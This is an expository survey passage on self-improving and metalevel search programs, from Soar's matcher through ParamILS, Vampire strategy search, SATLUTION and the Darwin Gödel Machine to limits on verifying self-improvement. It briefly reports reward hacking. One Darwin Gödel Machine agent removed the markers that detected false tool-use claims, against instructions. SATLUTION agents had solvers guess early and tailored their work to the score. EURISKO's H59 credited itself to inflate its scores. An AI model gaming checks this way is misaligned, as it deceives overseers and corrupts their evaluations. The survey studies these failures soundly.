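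In *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, Doorenbos (1995) ran seven Soar programs until each had learned more than 100,000 rules, and traced most of the slowdown to wasted work in the matcher. Soar used an algorithm called Rete, which stores partial matches so that it has to process only what has changed. Suppose a rule orders paper when a printer has run out and the cupboard is empty. When a printer runs out, Rete checks this rule even if the cupboard is full, and finds nothing to combine. With 100,000 rules, one new fact can trigger a huge number of these useless checks. They create no partial matches, which is probably why they didn't show up in the earlier measurements.

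Doorenbos's improved matcher, Rete/UL, disconnects a rule from new facts about one condition while another condition has no match, and reconnects it when that other condition gains one. The next table shows how many seconds each program took to solve a set of test problems before and after learning at least 100,000 rules.

| Program | Rete, before → after learning | Rete/UL, before → after learning |
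|---|---|---|
| Assembler | 805 → 1,641 | 756 → 175 |
| Dispatcher | 2,330 → 3,253 | 1,950 → 574 |
| Merle | 1,256 → 13,278 | 959 → 624 |
| Sched | 343 → 5,531 | 276 → 214 |
| Radar | 41 → 1,614 | 32 → 153 |
| SCA-Fixed | 55 → 2,678 | 55 → 67 |
| SCA-Random | 57 → 2,254 | 55 → 113 |

With the old matcher, learning slowed all seven programs. With the new one, it sped up the first four, which were meant to become faster. The other three learned to classify examples more accurately, so a small slowdown was acceptable.

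These results are evidence against the view that programs inevitably slow down when they learn about their own problem solving. Part of the slowdown came from an inefficient matcher, and better engineering removed that part. Faster hardware would not have done the same. On a computer ten times as fast, Merle with the old matcher would have taken 126 seconds before learning and 1,328 after, so learning would still have made it slower.

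The improvement has limits. SCA-Random still slowed down as it learned more rules, and Rete/UL does not speed up a single rule that is slow to match. Matching one rule is NP-hard in most rule languages, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *CORGI* (2025), which proposes a matching method with a quadratic guarantee, notes that the vast majority of rule-based systems still use variants of Rete.

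### Deciding whether to keep thinking

Utility accounting judges a rule by its average over many problems. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied similar accounting to every step of a search. In their theory of rational metareasoning, the net value of a computation is

expected value of the move chosen afterwards − value of the move chosen now − cost of the time.

Suppose a program prefers move A, with a value of 0.50, to move B, with an estimated value of 0.45. Looking further at B has a 20% chance of raising its estimate to 0.65 and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.40. If the estimate rises, the program switches to B and gains 0.15. Otherwise it still plays A. The expected gain is therefore 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, and the program should look further only if the time is worth less than that. A computation that can't change the program's choice has no value, even if it reveals a lot about the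 position.

Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) tested an algorithm called MGSS* in the board game Othello. MGSS* estimated the value of each possible search step, took the best one and stopped when none was worth the time it would take. It soundly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions.

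Examining fewer positions did not reduce MGSS*'s running time proportionally, because the program also had to estimate which position to examine next and keep its search tree in memory. Calculating the exact value of each step would mean considering every sequence of future computations, which could easily take longer than the search it was meant to guide. Russell and Wefald therefore treated each step as if it were the last. This keeps the overhead low but can stop the search too soon. For example, if the program would switch from move A to move B only after finding two separate weaknesses in A, neither finding alone would change its choice, so it gives both steps a value of zero. Russell and Wefald acknowledged that the assumption does not hold in general.

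Approximations that take little computation have been more common in game programs. The UCT formula used in Go, for example, needs only a few arithmetic operations and two counts for each move.

### OOPS and the Towers of Hanoi

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2004), or OOPS, searches for programs and lets them use earlier solutions. It gives each candidate program a share of computing time equal to its probability under the current settings. If a program has probability P and solves the problem in t steps, the search finds it after roughly t/P steps.

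The time needed to search for a program grows very quickly with the program's length. If there are 70 equally likely instructions, each instruction added to the program multiplies the search time by 70. In the same amount of time, a computer 1,000 times as fast can then find programs that are longer by fewer than two instructions.

OOPS lets the candidates improve these odds. It stores each successful program permanently, and a new candidate can call it, copy and edit it, or raise the probability of the instructions it contains. About half of the search time goes to extending the latest successful program and the other half to fresh programs. If the old solutions are useless, the search wastes only about half its time, whereas a bad chunk in Soar could increase computing time exponentially.

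Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or more than a billion for 30 disks. OOPS first had to find a program that writes any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which is a simpler recursive task. It then found a general Hanoi program that worked for up to 30 disks. The two searches took about four days in total on a personal computer.

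The Hanoi program began by raising the probability of the instructions in the earlier solution, which made the rest of its code much easier to find. Schmidhuber calculated that the search would otherwise have taken at least 1,000 times as long. The program clearly shortened its own search by changing it, although Schmidhuber had chosen both the instructions and a helpful first task. A single success also does not show how performance would grow with more computing time.

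### The Gödel machine

OOPS lets candidate programs alter the search, but not its basic rules for dividing time. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber proposed a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code, its goal and what its designer knows about the environment. While one part of the program works on ordinary tasks, another searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would help. The program makes the change only if it finds such a proof.

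The proof has to show that switching now has a higher expected value than keeping the current code, which would continue searching for other rewrites. A small improvement therefore does not qualify if waiting for a better one is worth more. If the initial description is correct, every rewrite is a good decision by the machine's measure of success.

This guarantee is very hard to obtain. If a proof searcher has ten plausible inferences at each step, there are 10^100 sequences of 100 steps, and a computer 1,000 times as fast can search only three steps deeper. Better provers can reduce the number of sequences they have to try, but the theorems are unusually hard because they concern the future behaviour of an entire program on a real computer, including the time the proof search itself uses. Somebody also has to describe the environment precisely enough for a proof to be possible.

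A Gödel machine may never make many useful changes, because it must first prove that each one is worth making. It could use results like those from chess programmers' test games only if its axioms allowed it to draw conclusions from samples, and even then it would still need the proof. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some rewrites could be beneficial even though no proof of the benefit exists within the machine's formal system, and no amount of computing power can remove this limit.

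In *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012), Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on the practical foundations, including a small programming language that lets a running program inspect and change its own state. Nobody appears to have built a complete Gödel machine that found a rewrite of itself and proved it useful. The later Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

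## Improving solvers automatically when a benchmark scores each change

Some programs try each change to a solver on a set of test problems and keep it if the score improves, whereas a Gödel machine must first prove that the change will help. The changes range from a single setting to the solver's entire code. Researchers have measured how much some of these programs gain from longer runs, so they provide the most direct test of whether computing power helps at the metalevel.

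### Tuning a solver's settings

A modern SAT solver has dozens of settings, such as how often it restarts and how many learned clauses it keeps. A solver with 26 settings and only four values for each would have about 4.5 × 10^15 combinations. Hutter, Hoos and colleagues (2014), in *ParamILS*, describe a program that searches for a good combination for one type of problem:

1. It compares the default settings with ten random combinations and starts from the best.
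2. It changes one setting at a time and keeps any change that makes the solver faster on a set of training problems, until no single change helps.
3. It makes three random changes to escape from that point, repeats step 2, and keeps the result if it is at least as good as before.
4. After each round, it has a 1% chance of starting again from a random combination.

Running the solver takes nearly all the computing time, so ParamILS stops a trial once it can no longer beat the best combination found so far. If that combination solves 100 training problems in 10 seconds altogether, ParamILS drops any new combination that spends more than 10 seconds on the first problem.

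One test used SPEAR, a SAT solver with 26 parameters. Its developer had written it for formulas used to check software for errors, and had spent a week tuning it by hand. ParamILS found parameter values that made it over 500 times as fast on these formulas and 4.5 times as fast on formulas about hardware. Values tuned on a general mix of industrial formulas had already made it 20 and 1.3 times as fast, respectively.

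A later program, SMAC, chooses its trials more carefully. It fits a statistical model to the running times measured so far, predicts how untested combinations would perform, and tries the most promising ones. Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues (2015), in *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)*, report two contests that tuned every solver automatically before testing it. In 2014 ParamILS, SMAC and a third tuning program each had two days on four cores for each solver and type of formula. The tuned solvers then had five minutes for each of several hundred new formulas. These are some of the results:

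| Solver | Type of formula | Test formulas | Unsolved with default settings | Unsolved after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbSAT | Random, five literals per clause | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Clasp | Placing rooks on a board | 351 | 81 | 0 |
| Lingeling | Randomly generated circuits | 302 | 30 | 18 |
| Lingeling | IBM hardware checks | 302 | 69 | 69 |
| Clasp | Low-autocorrelation sequences | 351 | 87 | 93 |

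Longer tuning helped most when the solver had more settings. With default settings, a solver with one setting left 2 formulas unsolved across three types of random formula, while Clasp, which has 75 settings, left 18. On the hardest type, the tuner SMAC took almost three hours to find any improvement to Clasp. Clasp then kept improving until the two-day limit and finished ahead of the other solver.

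More computing power did not help on the sequence formulas. After the contest, the organisers ran SMAC 32 times for ten days each. Unsolved training formulas fell from 86 to 83, but unsolved test formulas rose from 87 to 88. The organisers also tried 100 random combinations of settings. About a fifth beat Clasp's default on the rook formulas, but none did on the sequences. Among the best fifth, training scores predicted test scores very well for the rooks (a correlation of 0.98) but poorly for the sequences (0.49). Clasp also solved the rook formulas faster, so the tuning programs could run eight times as many trials on them.

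SATzilla chooses among several solvers instead of adjusting one. It measures features of a formula, such as the number of variables, the ratio of clauses to variables and the progress of a short trial search. Models trained on earlier runs use these features to predict each solver's running time, and SATzilla runs the solver predicted to be fastest. As with PRODIGY's learned rules, this helps only if the better choices save more time on average than it takes to measure the features.

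### Discovering strategies for Vampire

The theorem prover Vampire has more than 200 options, and *The Vampire Diary* (2025) notes that even experts' guesses about them are often wrong. Its developers have used a program called Spider to search for strategies since 2010. *BliStr* (2013) used ParamILS to search for strategies for the prover E. In *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction* (2024), Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda rebuilt Spider's method and ran it on 120 processor cores. Their program picks an unsolved problem and tries random strategies until one works. It adjusts that strategy to solve the problem faster, then runs it on all 7,866 problems in the collection. A separate program combines the strategies into a schedule that gives each one a share of the time.

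The table shows how many problems Vampire could solve in about two minutes each, using the strategies found so far.

| Length of search | Core-hours since previous row | Problems solved | Gain per 100 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default strategy) | – | 4,264 | – |
| 2 hours | 240 | 5,403 | 475 |
| 1 day | 2,640 | 6,197 | 30 |
| 20.1 days | 55,000 | 6,449 | 0.5 |

The search kept finding new solutions throughout, but it solved about 1,000 times as many new problems per core-hour in the first two hours as in the last 19 days. Some decline is inevitable because random strategies solve the easier problems first.

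A schedule also does better on the problems used to build it than on new ones. Bártek and colleagues built schedules from four-fifths of the problems and tested them on the rest, with about 32 seconds for each problem. When the counts were scaled up to the full collection, the schedules solved 5,986 training problems and 5,616 new ones. Giving more weight to solving many problems, and less to solving them quickly, lowered the training count to 5,905 but raised the count for new problems to 5,704.

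Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, added a small neural network that chooses which clause Vampire processes next. Their system alternates between trying to prove theorems and training the network to prefer the clauses that ended up in proofs. On 5,000 new problems from the Mizar library of formal mathematics, this doubled the number that Vampire's default strategy solved, from 1,543 to 3,101.

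A network trained on one collection usually made Vampire perform worse than its default on the others. The only exception was a network trained on the TPTP library, which helped on Mizar problems, but that benefit disappeared when the Mizar problems were removed from TPTP. A single network trained on all four collections for 17 days nearly matched the specialised ones.

Chvalovský and colleagues then ran two 20-day strategy searches on 15,500 TPTP problems. The strategies found without networks covered 12,720 problems, and those found with networks covered 13,195. Together they covered 13,247, only 4.1% more than the plain search. But with about 12 seconds per problem, the combined schedule solved 12.2% more problems than the plain one. The networks thus did more to speed up Vampire's proofs than to extend what it could prove.

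### Language models that write the changes

ParamILS and Spider can choose only among options that programmers have already built, whereas a language model can write new code. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in January 2024, uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite part of a program and an evaluator to run and score each version. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, applies the same idea to whole files of up to several hundred lines.

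*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's main loop. The system keeps a population of programs, and a language model writes variations of some of the better ones. An evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. This is close to genetic programming, with the language model in place of random mutation. AlphaEvolve has been applied to data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design, among other problems, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025).

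Writing the evaluator can take much of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

A better result from such a system may come from a better search or from a better language model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that beat two others on six of nine problems under matched settings and budgets, which suggests that the design of the search matters. The system also equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, but the two did not run under matched conditions, so that comparison doesn't show how much of the result came from the search and how much from the model.

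### SAT solvers rewritten by AI agents

In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to complete SAT solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another wrote the code. The new solver first had to handle 115 easy formulas, then a larger set on which separate programs checked every assignment and proof. If it passed, 800 computers ran it on the 400 formulas from the 2024 competition in about an hour, and the results went back to the planning model.

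After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the solvers on the 2025 competition's formulas, which the system had not used. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344, compared with 334 for that year's winner on the same computers, so the gains carried over to new formulas. On the 2024 formulas, the solvers improved fastest in the first five to ten cycles, partly by combining strengths of the original five solvers. They overtook the 2025 winner on those formulas only at about cycle 50.

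People supplied the evaluator and a set of starting rules for the agents. In a 20-cycle trial without these rules, seven versions failed and eight were much slower. Some changes made a solver stop early and guess that a formula had a solution, a shortcut that the checks on assignments and proofs can catch. Yu and colleagues withheld the competition's scoring formula from the agents until after cycle 33 so that they would not tailor solvers to it. Even so, the agents concentrated on formulas without solutions when they saw mainly the number of formulas solved, and shifted towards formulas with solutions once the score also rewarded speed.

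### The Darwin Gödel Machine

SATLUTION's agents rewrite a solver, but the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the agent that makes the changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
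2. That agent reads the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The language model itself never changes, and the agents cannot alter the rules for choosing from the archive.

One run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and raised the score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, from 20.0% to 50.0%. Another run raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included more precise editing tools and a procedure that tries a task several times and picks the best attempt.

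Zhang and colleagues also ran the first and last agents with different language models, which helps separate the effect of the search from that of the model.

| Benchmark | Language model | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
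| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, replacing Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7 did not help the starting agent but added 9.5 points to the evolved agent's score. On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.7 added 21 points to the starting agent's score, more than the 80 rounds of self-modification had gained. With Claude 3.7, the evolved agent scored only about one point higher than the starting agent.

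The improvements partly carried over to new tasks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the starting agent.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on whether they falsely claimed to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the scoring program used to detect false claims, although it had been instructed not to.

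### Does one improvement make the next easier?

Most of these experiments cannot answer this question because they use a fixed procedure to improve a separate program. A faster SAT solver lets ParamILS finish its trials sooner but does not improve how it chooses which parameter settings to try.

Hutter and colleagues used one version of ParamILS to tune another. Average performance improved in four of five tests and fell in the fifth, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

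Spider's method gained more from using its own earlier results. Bártek and colleagues ran one search that chose option values uniformly at random and another that favoured values from earlier successful strategies. After about five days, the first had covered 6,324 problems and the second 6,607. However, the second search had a head start because its preferences came from an earlier experiment.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides the most direct test of whether self-modification improves later changes. In one version, the original agent made every change, so it could not use later improvements to make better changes. That version scored 39.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 50.0% for the full system. Only 32.5% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system, so self-modification made later changes more likely to work. On a 50-task sample from Polyglot, the full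 system scored 38% and the restricted version 28%, a difference of only five tasks. Three runs of the full system on that sample averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues left open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would keep improving in a longer run.

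## Cheap and reliable evaluation as the common factor

SATLUTION and the Darwin Gödel Machine both improved programs by rewriting their code, whereas EURISKO's changes to its own control loop always introduced bugs. The newer systems used language models to write the changes and benchmarks to score them. The benchmarks may explain the difference, and the same explanation applies to generic search. More computing power lets a program try more candidates, but this helps only if the program can identify the good ones correctly and with little computation.

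*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* similarly proposes that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. The essay lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. A sudoku grid has the first four. A new diet has almost none of them. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that is healthy would take years.

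| Method | Candidate | Cost of one evaluation | Reliability | Measured return to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, alpha-beta | Position | About a microsecond | Approximate | 303 Elo per doubling, falling to 79 |
| Go, playouts | Position | One random game | Biased in capturing races | 392 Elo per doubling, falling to 60 |
| Go, neural networks | Position | One network evaluation | Better, but weak on ladders | About 150 to 200 Elo per doubling |
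| SAT solving | Assignment | One pass through the formula | Exact | 2003 solvers finished about twice as many formulas on a 2019 computer as on a 1999 one |
| Saturation proving | Finished proof | Often milliseconds | Exact | 23-fold speedup from 24 processes on one problem |
| Genetic programming | Circuit | One simulation | As good as the simulator | No controlled measurement |
| PRODIGY | Learned rule | Many sample problems | Uncertain, since rules share credit | None |
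| EURISKO, fleets | Fleet | 2 to 30 minutes per battle | Same rules as the tournament | None |
| EURISKO, heuristics | Heuristic | About ten times the effort of testing a concept | Doubtful | None |
| Strategy search for Vampire | Strategy | Up to 7,866 proof attempts | Good on similar problems | 475 more problems per 100 core-hours, falling to 0.5 |
| SATLUTION | SAT solver | About an hour on 800 computers | Good, with checked answers | Beat the 2025 winner after 70 cycles |
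| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agent | A set of programming tasks | Partly carried over to other tasks | 20% to 50% in 80 rounds |

The returns are measured in different units, so the rows cannot be ranked. Most of the missing measurements are in rows where evaluation is slow or doubtful, so the table does not show that returns in those rows are low.

Better evidence comes from cases where the evaluation changed and the rest of the method stayed similar. After neural networks replaced random playouts in Go, doubling the search was again worth more than 100 Elo points. Automatic tuning helped the SAT solver Clasp on the rook formulas, where training scores predicted test scores reliably, but not on the sequence formulas, where they predicted them poorly. The rook formulas were also faster to solve, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from reliable evaluation and how much from fast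 evaluation.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration. A program has an amount of computing power C, and each trial costs c, so it can test C/c candidates. A share p of them are real improvements. The evaluation accepts a share s of the real improvements and a share f of the rest. The share of accepted candidates that are real improvements is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose p = 0.01, s = 0.9 and f = 0.02, and the program tests 10,000 candidates. It accepts 90 of the 100 real improvements and 198 of the 9,900 other candidates, so only 31% of the changes it accepts are real improvements. With ten times as much computing power, it accepts 900 real improvements and 1,980 others, so the proportion is still 31%. Because the formula contains neither C nor c, a faster computer or a test that needs less computation produces more improvements but leaves the proportion of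 mistakes unchanged.

| Change to the example | Sound share |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Ten times as much computing power | 31% |
| f falls to 0.002 | 82% |
| f falls to 0 | 100% |
| p rises to 0.1 | 83% |
| p falls to 0.001 | 4% |

A program can sometimes lower f by using more computing power. If the errors are random and independent, testing every accepted candidate a second time raises the share that are sound from 31% to 95% and takes only about 3% more computation. Chess programmers do something similar when they play thousands of games to test a small change. But repeating a test does not remove a systematic error. MoGo, for example, misjudged capturing races no matter how many playouts it ran.

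*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies this problem in language models that write short programs. It examines what happens when a model keeps trying until a program passes a limited set of tests, and uses a much larger set to determine whether the program is correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the limited tests because those tests contained only whole numbers.

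Weaker models produced more of these false successes. Some could not have matched a single attempt by the stronger model GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. False successes also became more common as the number of attempts grew, because the easy tasks were solved early and the hard ones remained. This resembles a fall in p in the model above. When a faulty program was assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even ignoring the computation used. Stroebl and colleagues name proof checkers as an exception, because a correct checker never accepts a false proof.

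### How errors compound

A bad candidate does little harm if the program can discard it later, as genetic programming usually does, but it does more if later changes build on it. If a program builds on ten accepted changes and each has a 31% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is about one in 100,000. Even at 99%, the chance that 100 changes are all sound is only 37%.

A change to the evaluation itself is worse. If it doubles f from 0.02 to 0.04, the share of the next round that is sound falls from 31% to 19%, and another doubling lowers it to 10%. EURISKO's heuristic H59 corrupted the scores in roughly this way by adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

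*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) analyses a program that keeps changing its own parameters, with a test meant to block unsafe changes. The expected number of unsafe changes accepted over an endless run stays finite only if the test's error rate keeps falling. But a statistical test that accepts fewer unsafe changes also accepts fewer safe ones. If the error rate falls quickly enough, for example in proportion to 1/n² at step n, the program eventually stops improving.

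Scrivens also calculated the effect over a finite run. Suppose the test gives each change a score, and the average scores of safe and unsafe changes are one standard deviation apart. A test that accepts only one in a million unsafe changes can then accept at most about 87 in a million safe changes. A test that proves each change safe could accept about half of the safe changes.

A proof that a change to a program is safe can be simple. If the program's behaviour shifts by at most L per unit of change and is a distance m from being unsafe, every change smaller than m/L is safe. In an experiment with the language model GPT-2, this kind of test accepted 35% of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, assuming that the estimates of L were correct. The test cannot approve a large change, however good, and proving that a change is safe does not show that it is an improvement.

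Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no test that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Their proof uses a new version of a program that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way.

Limiting both the length of each test and the number of proposals avoids this contradiction, but the guarantee then covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of changes that each raised the measured score and lowered true performance. In practice, a change might fix one task in a benchmark and break two abilities the benchmark does not cover.

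### A proof checker and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2026, mathematics came close to having an evaluation that never accepts a wrong result. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and published its 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

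Checking the proof was fast for its size. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. These times exclude compiling the code. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

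This comparison matters because a checker does not test whether a formal statement matches what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. The same post examined 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code and found that in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

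The checker can also contain mistakes. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's own checker. In response, Lean's developers added more checkers, one of which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that some people feared AI agents would exploit a flaw instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent do so without being told to. The verified checker was among those used on the Riemann proof.

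The case fits the evaluation explanation, but reliable checking was not enough on its own. Proof checkers had existed for decades, and the proof appeared only when an AI system could propose good enough steps. Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Moser and colleagues' results suggest that testing whether an AI is better is much harder than checking whether a proof is valid.

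### Game trees where deeper search plays worse

If an evaluation is imperfect, searching deeper can make a program play worse. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Don Beal found in 1980 that in a simple mathematical model, minimax values were less reliable than the scores they were computed from. Dana Nau independently found a large class of games with this problem, which researchers call game-tree pathology.

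Searching deeper can make a program's judgments less accurate. Suppose every position is either won or lost for the player to move, each offers two moves, and 38% of positions are lost at every level. Suppose also that the evaluation is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. A position is lost if both moves lead to a win for the opponent. A program looking one ply ahead recognises this only if it judges both resulting positions correctly, so it misjudges 19% of lost positions (1 − 0.9²). It misjudges only about 7% of won positions. The overall error rate rises from 10% to 11.7% after one ply and 19% after four. In games like this, very deep search is little better than choosing moves at random, unless it reaches the end of the game.

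Chess programs do not behave this way. One possible reason, given in *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model*, is that in real games the positions that follow from a given position tend to be similar. A player who is a queen ahead is still ahead after most moves, so the true values do not vary independently as they do in the calculation. Deeper search also reaches captures and checkmates, which are easier to judge than the positions that lead to them.

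Deeper search can help even when the scores contain no information. The Chess Programming Wiki describes a 1994 experiment by Beal and Martin Smith in which chess programs that gave random scores to the positions where the search stopped played better when they searched deeper. A likely reason is that the highest of many random numbers tends to be larger than the highest of a few. With numbers between 0 and 1, the highest of 30 averages 0.97, compared with 0.83 for the highest of five. The program therefore prefers positions that give it many moves and its opponent few, which is often good play.

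Chess may still have this problem to some extent. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau argue in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* that every game that both players can win should have some parts where deeper search is harmful. They changed minimax to detect these parts and stop searching there. The value of more computing power therefore depends on how a program combines its evaluations as well as on how accurate each one is. Averaging reduces independent errors, while picking the highest score favours positions that the program has overrated.

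### Easy to check, hard to find

SAT is a difficult case for the explanation in the opposite direction, because solvers can check an assignment exactly in one pass but still cannot solve some formulas in practice. If a formula has 300 variables and one solution, a random assignment is correct with probability 2^−300. In the model, f is zero and everything the program accepts is sound, but it will almost certainly never accept anything. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that internet security depends on problems whose solutions take a split second to check but are practically impossible to find.

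A good evaluation of partial progress can help a search more than a perfect check at the end. SAT solvers do much better than random guessing because they can reject unfinished assignments as well as complete ones. Genetic programming benefits when a partly working circuit scores better than a useless one. Saturation provers have no comparably reliable way to judge whether a single clause is useful.

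Reliable evaluation that takes little computation is not sufficient if the search's rules allow only very long proofs, as with the pigeonhole principle. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that extra computation helps a language model only if the model produces useful candidates and the system can evaluate them reliably.

### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

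Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* offers a different explanation. It argues that building human knowledge into AI programs helps at first but later holds back progress, and that breakthroughs eventually come from using more computation for search and learning. Stockfish fits this account well, since a trained network replaced its hand-written evaluation. EURISKO, with its hand-written heuristics, seems to fit it too.

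Other cases fit Sutton's account less well. Hand-designed methods for learning from conflicts gave SAT solvers much of their power, and a hand-designed split probably accounted for most of the time saved on the empty hexagon proof. Human knowledge about how to search often made extra computing power more useful. Sutton's account also overlaps with the explanation based on evaluation, because search and learning both need some way to tell good results from bad ones.

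Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied that large-scale learning still needs human ingenuity, but in different places. For example, people designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, which the networks would otherwise have needed far more computation to learn. People also choose the network's structure and label its training data. Brooks therefore wanted comparisons to count everything a solution requires, including this human work.

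By that standard, some of the search programs look less generic. Circuit simulators contain decades of engineering knowledge, and AlphaEvolve's users usually have to supply an evaluator for each problem. People contributed much of their knowledge through the evaluation, which supports the evaluation explanation in one respect. It also weakens the contrast between generic search and hand-built design, since a fixed search procedure may depend on an elaborate hand-built test.

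### Representation

Lenat and Brown attributed AM's success and EURISKO's difficulties to representation, which affects how often a small change produces something meaningful. In the model, a better representation raises p. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the sound share from 31% to 83% with the same unreliable evaluation, about as much as cutting f to a tenth of its value would.

EURISKO directly supports this explanation. After Lenat divided its heuristics into smaller pieces, the same kinds of change began to produce useful heuristics, although the heuristics were no easier to test. Language models may help for the same reason, because they are much more likely than random mutation to propose code that runs. But representation does not explain why more playouts failed to correct MoGo's errors in capturing races, where the good moves were already among the candidates. The quality of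 both the candidates and the evaluation seems to matter.

### Selection bias and unequal spending

The comparison may also be unfair because people remember successful search methods and forget most of the failures. Chess, SAT solving and theorem proving are famous partly because faster computers helped them. Comparing them with EURISKO means comparing several successes with one well-known project that stalled. If 100 search projects and ten reflective projects each had a 5% chance of success, five search projects would succeed on average, and there would be a 60% chance that no reflective project succeeded, even though the two approaches were equally promising.

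Success can also change how people classify a program. Few people call a solver's activity scores or Deep Thought's choice of positions metareasoning, so people credit some working metalevel methods to search. A fairer comparison would list every project of both kinds begun in a certain period, before looking at their results. Selection bias cannot explain results within a single program, such as the shrinking value of MoGo's playouts, but it weakens any general conclusion based on one approach being better known than the other.

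Reflective programs may have had too little computing time. By the more cautious of the earlier estimates, EURISKO's 1,300 hours of fleet design would take at most about an hour on a modern processor core. The proof for Schur number five used more than 100,000 times as much computing time. Differences in evaluation could explain part of this gap, since a team that can show rising tournament scores has a better case for more machines than one whose results need expert interpretation.

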